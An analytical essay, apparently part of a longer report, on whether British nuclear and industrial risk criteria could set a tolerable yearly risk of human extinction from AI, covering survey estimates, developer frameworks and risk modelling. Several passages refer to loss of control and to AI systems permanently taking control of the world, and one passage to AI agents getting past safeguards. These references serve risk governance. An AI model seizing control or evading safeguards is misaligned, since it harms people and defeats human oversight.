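Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a limit based on nuclear safety. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if a nuclear meltdown is acceptable once in ten million years, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year.

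Russell's starting figure of one in ten million is stricter than British practice if a meltdown means serious damage to the reactor core. EDF and AREVA's estimate for Hinkley Point C's reactor design was seven times higher, and ONR accepted their analysis. One in ten million is also ONR's lower figure for accidents causing a hundred deaths. Russell therefore bases his limit on a level regarded as comfortably safe rather than on the highest risk a regulator would tolerate.

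Russell's limit for extinction, which would kill about eight billion people, is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a nuclear meltdown. Even a criterion line with a slope of −1 would require a far stricter limit. Russell did not present the figure as derived from a formula, and it is mainly useful for showing how far published estimates of AI risk are from anything a nuclear regulator would consider.

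| Source of the figure | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposed limit | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | One year |
| Expert survey, 2026 | Catastrophic harm in each of 18 risk areas | At least 10% | Five years |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 10% | None stated |
| Elon Musk | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20% | None stated |
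| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 25% | None stated |

The executives' figures are personal judgements given without a period, so they can't be compared directly with a yearly limit. A 10% chance within ten years is about 1 in 100 a year, while the same chance spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Even 1 in 1,000 is 100,000 times the higher end of Russell's range and a million times the lower end. Russell says current AI systems exceed the acceptable risk by these same multiples, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

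The survey figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts on what would happen if AI development continued as usual. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or roughly 2,000 times ONR's upper figure for a hundred-death accident. But the survey's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a cyberattack could cause the financial loss without killing anyone. The 18 areas must also overlap, because if they were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of a catastrophe in one of them within five years. The survey is good evidence that many experts are worried, but its figures are not suitable for an F-N graph.

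Comparing AI with other industries has become a common political argument. Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. According to NDTV, Russell has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. If governments set levels for several death tolls, the result would be close to a criterion line.

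### Modelling the risk

Applying any such limit would require an estimate of the risk. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), an early review of techniques, included ALARP and F-N diagrams but treated the diagrams as a special case of a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood and severity. This overlooks an advantage of F-N curves, which add together the frequencies of separate dangers. A matrix could rate each of twenty ways of killing a hundred people as acceptable without showing their combined frequency.

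*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a more recent report on a workshop of 22 experts, draws on the nuclear industry's methods of analysis, particularly those in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. Jackson, Raman and colleagues think these methods need considerable adaptation because analysts can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but cannot do the same for a general-purpose AI system. People use it for tasks its developers never considered, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its mistakes may not look like mistakes.

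One adaptation, by Wisakanto and colleagues, replaces the list of component failures with a systematic survey of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, available tools and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace how these features could lead to harm, and also work backward from each harm to the features that would make it possible. They place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions, because there is no failure history from which to calculate a precise figure.

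Jackson and colleagues compare two further proposals. One estimates risk through detailed scenarios, and the other sets limits using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on what has already happened. To illustrate the network with invented figures, suppose analysts expect ten serious attempts a year to make a certain weapon. One group in five obtains the materials, one in a hundred of those makes the weapon work, and one in ten of those uses it. Multiplying these figures gives 0.002 attacks a year, or one every 500 years.

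If an AI system doubles the chance of making the weapon work, the frequency doubles to once in 250 years. But a group that gets good technical help with one step will probably get it with the next. If the chance of using the weapon doubles as well, the frequency becomes once in 125 years. An analyst who treats the steps as unrelated will miss this, just as an analyst of a reactor might miss a power cut that stops two sets of pumps. The network includes such links, and analysts can update it after new test results or incidents. But it needs many more probabilities, and most of them have to come from experts who may be poor at estimating them.

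Even the simple version is very uncertain. If each of its four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the answer could be wrong by a factor of up to 81. That range is wider than in many nuclear estimates, though ONR accepts that the amount of radioactivity escaping from a fire may be uncertain by a factor of 1,000. The bigger difference from the nuclear case is that ONR has a fairly good estimate of how often the fire starts.

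### What governments and developers require

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The companies could define these by capabilities, estimates of risk, or other means. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU said that they also intended to identify thresholds, but neither document gives a numerical threshold.

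The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do agree to model and estimate systemic risks, including loss of control. The code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that experts have not agreed on what they are. Each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable, mainly by defining tiers of capability, so it can comply without stating a tolerable frequency of deaths.

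Loss of control also features in a US Senate bill and in California's SB 53, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note. The Californian law, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. HSE's reference point starts at almost the same number of deaths, but it also specifies a frequency, once in 5,000 years, which the Californian definition lacks. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks but lets them choose their own thresholds.

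AI developers have mostly based their safety thresholds on what their models can do, rather than on numerical levels of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with established safety standards, which normally require an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, described severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but set no limit on its probability.

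*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on how well they stated the largest risk they would accept, preferably as a probability and a severity. One developer scored 7% for its risk tolerance because it had only implied one. Its limit for weapons was the point at which an AI system could enable a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably. As of December 2026, no major developer seems to have stated the largest risk of deaths it would accept.

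### AI in Britain's National Risk Register

The British government rates many other dangers by likelihood and severity. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) explains that departments describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and estimate its likelihood over the next two to five years. The new edition covers 95 risks, up from 89. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the register rates a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the most severe.

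AI does not appear to have a rating of its own. Defence Online (2026) lists new entries for cyberattacks on water, data and police systems, which AI could make more likely, but none for AI itself. The government instead discusses AI in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers risks that do their damage gradually. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The minister replied that the science and technology department's own AI risk register already covered it (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

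A rating would not have settled whether the risk was tolerable, because the register helps officials prepare for emergencies and sets no limits. Its scale is also too coarse. In the 2023 edition, the lowest band covered any likelihood below 0.2%. An accident expected once in 5,000 years, which is HSE's limit, has a 0.1% chance of happening within five years, so it would be in the same band as one expected once in ten million years.

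### Objections and replies

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply them. Koessler and colleagues largely agree. There have been few incidents to learn from, developers know most about the AI systems, and governments know most about potential attackers. Attackers also look for another route when one is blocked, whereas strengthening a valve does not make the pump beside it more likely to fail.

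This objection applies especially to Russell's figure. Even for conventional safety-critical software, HSE would not accept a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands. AI systems are harder to test than conventional software, so no developer could credibly demonstrate a risk of 1 in 100 million a year. Russell's supporters could answer that the burden of proof lies with developers, just as a nuclear operator that can't make its safety case isn't allowed to build the reactor. But if every developer would fail, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have the same effect, and the proposal amounts to stopping development until someone can show that it is safe. Supporters can argue for that directly, without defending a specific figure.

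A more modest limit could still give a false impression of precision. If a company announced that its new system had a 1 in 90,000 chance of causing a mass-casualty attack, below a limit of 1 in 80,000, readers might not realise that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. Koessler and colleagues reply that risk limits should for now inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. British safety regulators use their numbers similarly, but they can also rely on established good practice and a legal duty to reduce risk. Britain has no equivalent licence for frontier AI, so regulators would have less to rely on besides the number.

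Companies would also have a strong incentive to produce low estimates. Estimates can be lowered without bad faith. EDF and AREVA, for example, dealt with one of their reactor's larger estimated risks by improving the model, not the plant. With AI, the inputs are mostly opinions, so there is more room to adjust them. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking outside assessors to estimate only one step each, such as acquiring or releasing a biological weapon, so that no one can aim for a particular total. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but assessors working separately might overlook the links between steps.

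Capability limits avoid some of these difficulties, since a tester can observe whether an AI system completes a task. But a company that releases a system just below its capability limit has still judged some chance of disaster acceptable, whether or not it has written down a figure. Asking companies for their risk estimates and the assumptions behind them would at least let outsiders see which assumptions matter most. This seems worthwhile even while the estimates are too uncertain to compare with a limit.

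Better data would help more than a better choice of limit. In October 2026, the government said it would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Its AI minister also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not "adequately control", but did not say how low those risks would have to be. Reports of near misses would not reveal the chance of extinction, but they could show how often AI agents get past a particular safeguard, much as nuclear analysts had failure rates for pumps and valves.

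## What the British criteria imply for a risk to the whole population

British regulators wrote their criteria for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. Neither HSE nor ONR has set a tolerable risk for an event that kills everyone, which some researchers fear advanced AI could cause. Simple arithmetic can extend the criteria to such an event, but the results range from a risk most people would find appalling to one too small to measure.

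### From fifty deaths to eight billion

The table extends both regulators' upper limits to events that would kill everyone in the UK (68 million people) or everyone in the world (8.2 billion). Neither regulator has made or endorsed these extrapolations.

| Upper limit | Everyone in the UK, per year | Everyone in the world, per year | Expected deaths a year, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's point, as written | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.6 million |
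| Target 9's BSL, as written | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| HSE's point, slope −1 | 1 in 6.8 billion | 1 in 820 billion | 0.01 |
| Target 9's BSL, slope −1 | 1 in 68 billion | 1 in 8.2 trillion | 0.001 |
| HSE's point, slope −2 | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁰ | almost nil |
| Target 9's BSL, slope −2 | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 6.7 × 10²⁰ | almost nil |

Read literally, Target 9 would permit human extinction once in 100,000 years. Extrapolating from HSE's point with a slope of −1 gives a limit of about 1.2 in a trillion a year, and extrapolating from Target 9 with a slope of −2 gives about 1.5 in 10²¹ a year.

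The two starting points differ only by a factor of 20, so nearly all of this spread comes from the slope. The world's population is 82 million times Target 9's hundred deaths, so each extra unit of slope makes the limit 82 million times stricter. Even a change from −1 to −1.1 makes it about six times stricter. Between 100 and 1,000 deaths, where engineers use such lines, the same change alters the limit by only about a quarter. IGEM, the professional body for gas engineers, publishes a graph with the same line as HSE's at a slope of −1. It says the graph "has no specific provenance" and stops it at 1,000 deaths.

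Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made a similar calculation after fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. He started from British guidelines on buried radioactive waste, which he read as ruling out a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. Scaled in proportion to six billion deaths, this gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. That is roughly a thousand times stricter than the limit scaled from HSE's point at the same slope, only because the waste guidelines are stricter. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, instead derived an acceptable risk of 1 in 10²⁰ or less from three duties to future people.

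### Why nobody could demonstrate the smallest figures

An event with a frequency of 1.5 in 10²¹ a year would be expected once in about 50 billion times the age of the universe. An analyst can easily write down a number that small, but may be wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster.

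Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this precisely. A report that gives a one in a billion chance of catastrophe is really giving the chance if its own argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The true chance of a flaw is probably higher. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the best journals. They also cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

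If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk could be much higher, but it could be lower by at most one in a billion.

A second, independent argument helps because both would have to be flawed. With the same odds, a developer would need three independent arguments to get below HSE's 1.2 in a trillion and six to get below 1.5 in 10²¹. Arguments about the safety of one AI system are unlikely to be independent, since they tend to rely on the same tests and the same assumptions about how the system works. A regulator who adopted the smallest figures would in effect ban anything for which someone could describe a plausible route to extinction.

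### When individual and societal risk coincide

Around an ordinary plant, a resident's risk is much lower than the frequency of accidents, because most people nearby survive even the worst one. If an event kills everyone, each person's yearly risk equals the yearly frequency of the event. The limit on individual risk for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, therefore applies directly to that frequency, without a slope relating frequency to the number of deaths.

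At that limit, the risk of extinction would amount to 820,000 expected deaths a year. Even at the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year, it would amount to 8,200. For an event of this size, the individual limit is stricter than HSE's point as written but looser than every other figure in the table.

The individual limit gives such a high figure because it was meant for the few people who live closest to a hazard. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that a low average risk to each person could still add up to an unacceptable total across a population. The individual limit can therefore show that an extinction risk is too high, but not that it is low enough.

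Some published estimates exceed even the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30 over a century, which is about 1 in 3,000 a year. His figure for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 over a century, is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is within the individual limit and equal to Target 9's BSL. Russell's comparison of AI with his own proposed limit implied a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the individual limit. These are all personal judgements, but anyone who accepts Russell's figure can conclude that the risk is intolerable by British standards without taking a view on slopes.

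### Where the comparison with an industrial site fails

Expected deaths are an average over a long run of accidents, but extinction can happen only once. A risk of 82,000 expected deaths a year would in practice mean no deaths until everybody died. Kent thought the average was still informative. One published upper bound on the risk from the Brookhaven collider, 1 in 50 million over ten years, allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The head of a CERN safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent's argument requires only that losing six billion people is at least six billion times as bad as losing one. The British railway surveys found little support for giving extra weight to accidents that kill 30 people, but that gives little reason to think extinction would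 be less bad than the number of deaths implies.

A second difficulty is that a limit for each site does not cap the combined risk, and everyone is exposed to every source of extinction risk. If twenty AI developers each kept to 1 in 10,000 a year, each person's risk would be about 1 in 500. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the British nuclear limits as risks "per plant-year". If regulators set limits for each AI system in the same way, the problem would be worse, because a thousand systems at 1 in 10,000 each would give almost a 10% chance of extinction every year. In its 2014 principles, ONR applies the individual limit to all the facilities on a site together. For extinction, the equivalent would be one allowance for the whole world, and no existing body could share it out.

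Developers may also argue that if they stop, a less careful rival will build something more dangerous. British law gives an operator little room for this argument. ONR's 2025 guide to the ALARP duty excludes risks outside the operator's own undertaking. HSE gives the example of a railway, which need not consider whether higher fares would lead passengers to travel by car, which is more dangerous, although the government may consider this. A race between AI developers would likewise be a matter for governments.

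Safety regulation also depends on people surviving to learn from accidents. Inquiries followed Flixborough, Clapham Junction and Ladbroke Grove, and reactor operators changed their plants after Fukushima. The last stage of HSE's decision process is to check whether its measures worked and revise them if they didn't. Nobody can do this after extinction, so regulators would have to learn from smaller accidents and near misses. Some of these have been recorded for older dangers. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord's book *The Precipice* recounts nuclear close calls and escapes of deadly pathogens from laboratories. But a near miss is useful only if the eventual disaster would start in a similar way.

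Finally, calling a risk tolerable means judging that its benefits make it worthwhile for society. A British regulator can claim to speak for British society, but most of the people an AI disaster would kill live elsewhere and have no say in British decisions. The benefits of AI might be enormous, and could include saving many lives, but they would be spread unevenly, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who must decide how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster growth, when the risk rises with output. If each doubling of people's consumption improves their lives less than the last, the planner accepts very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. If each doubling improves their lives by the same amount or more, the planner accepts far more risk, and how much depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. Two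 governments that agreed about the danger could therefore still disagree about whether to proceed.

### People who would never be born

A death toll of 8.2 billion leaves out everyone who would have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war killing everyone would be very much worse than one killing 99% of people, and that the difference between these two wars was greater than the difference between the 99% war and peace. On an F-N graph the two death tolls are almost indistinguishable, and with a slope of −1 the limit for killing everyone is only 1% stricter than the limit for killing 99%.

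Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, given in *Extinction of the human species*, also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. If AI systems permanently took control of the world but left most people alive, a criterion based on deaths would barely reflect the harm.

Kent tried to include future people in his calculation. If ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, continued for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, extinction now would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so including them tightened his limit from 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10²² a year.

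Critics dispute both the principle and the number. Many philosophers deny that failing to bring someone into existence harms that person, and Kent conceded that it was hard to say whom the loss of future generations would harm. He found support in the waste guidelines, which gave people living at any future time at least as much protection as people alive now. ONR's 2026 draft has a similar principle. But these rules protect people who will exist and might be harmed by radioactive waste, and don't imply a duty to ensure that future people exist.

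The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the number. He argues that anyone who thinks extinction is likely this century should usually expect it to be likely in later centuries too, which makes the expected future short. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, extinction now would prevent about 40 billion future lives, or five times the present population instead of ten million times. Eliminating this century's risk would add only one century to the expected future.

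*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a constant extinction rate is the wrong model when the rate is unknown. At a steady 0.1% a year, the figure used in the Stern Review on climate change, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0.2% or almost zero, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 50%. A yearly criterion would treat these two cases alike, although the expected future is far longer in the second.

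This dispute makes little difference to whether a particular AI system would pass, because nobody could demonstrate compliance with either 1 in 10¹⁵ or 1 in 10²². The dispute matters much more when deciding how much a society should spend on reducing the risk.

### A danger that comes once or keeps growing

All the British criteria use yearly risk, which suits a plant that runs in much the same way for decades. The danger from AI might be concentrated in the few years when developers first build systems more capable than people. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* reports a survey in which the median answer from 738 AI experts was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Averaged over a century, that is 1 in 2,000 a year, which exceeds the individual limit, but averaged over a thousand years the same danger is 1 in 20,000 a year, which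 is within it.

Nuclear inspectors already deal with a smaller version of this problem. An operator may need to accept a higher risk for a while, for example to break open an old waste store and make it safe. ONR's 2026 draft allows this, but the operator cannot justify it solely by numerical estimates, by averaging the risk over a longer period, or by arguing that the period is short. The operator must also monitor the plant and consider how to reverse the situation or regain control if something goes wrong. Inspectors are to be wary if the operator keeps extending the deadline.

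These conditions would be hard for an AI developer to meet. Nobody could regain control after losing it, so the developer would have to show that it could detect the problem and turn back beforehand. The dangerous period also has no obvious end. Under ONR's ALARP guide, an operator can argue from a plant's short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, usually within ten years, and the risk stays below the BSL.

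Averaging can also hide a rising risk. If the risk of extinction started at 1 in a million a year and doubled annually, the average over eight years would be about 1 in 31,000, within the individual limit, but the risk in the eighth year would be 1 in 7,800, over the limit. A regulator would have to judge each year separately and consider the next year's risk in advance.

### What could carry over to AI

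Stating a limit in advance would be useful even if the figure were rough. The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider first said that upper bounds on the risk of destroying the Earth, one of them as high as 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but by his account the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original paper. If there had been an agreed limit, someone would have had to compare the bound with it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for AI in uses such as emergency medicine, where there is no accident record or existing consensus. Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds for the most dangerous systems, such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, as too vague to enforce consistently.

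Kent was not persuaded that natural extinction risks offer a less arbitrary limit. Kent puts the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year, the same range Russell proposed for AI. But an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually, and people may be able to deflect asteroids.

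Separate upper and lower levels are harder to apply to a risk to the whole population. An upper level could mark the risk at which a developer should have to stop. But an extinction risk at the lower nuclear level, 1 in 10 million a year, would still mean 820 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death, removing that risk would be worth about £1.6 billion a year, so a regulator would have no good reason to stop asking for improvements at that level.

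The ALARP duty has no such cut-off, although under ONR's guide a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable. Beckstead, Singer and Wage argue similarly about extinction. They say that nobody sane would ignore a 1 in 1,000 risk of a reactor meltdown, and that people should reduce a small risk of a truly catastrophic outcome when the cost is acceptable.

Halving an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year would prevent 41,000 expected deaths annually, worth £82 billion at £2 million each, or £10 for every person on Earth. If the regulator counted only deaths in Britain, the figure would be £680 million. The gross disproportion test would raise either amount, and under ONR's guide the operator's ability to pay is irrelevant. The British value of a prevented death is too high for most of the world, where people have much less to spend on safety, but a tenth of it would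 still justify spending more than £8 billion a year.

When nobody knows how often an accident might happen, both regulators focus on the hazard. ONR's inspectors may concentrate on what could happen instead of how often, and operators must not leave severe accidents out of their analysis solely because they seem rare. HSE goes further where the likelihood is highly uncertain, assuming that the event will happen and considering only the consequences. It also recognises that some consequences may be too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

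Taken alone, this approach could forbid almost anything, since people can imagine how most new technologies might lead to disaster. HSE therefore asks for good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, based on either evidence or a plausible causal explanation. The philosopher Huw Price discusses a related objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), that a large enough imagined disaster could justify any precaution. He replies that this objection has little relevance to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

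If the benefits cannot justify the risk, HSE considers a ban, but it says a ban is an incomplete solution when a hazard is already widespread, as with asbestos in old buildings. The same would apply to a dangerous AI system that thousands of people had already downloaded, so a regulator relying on a ban would have to impose it before the system was released.
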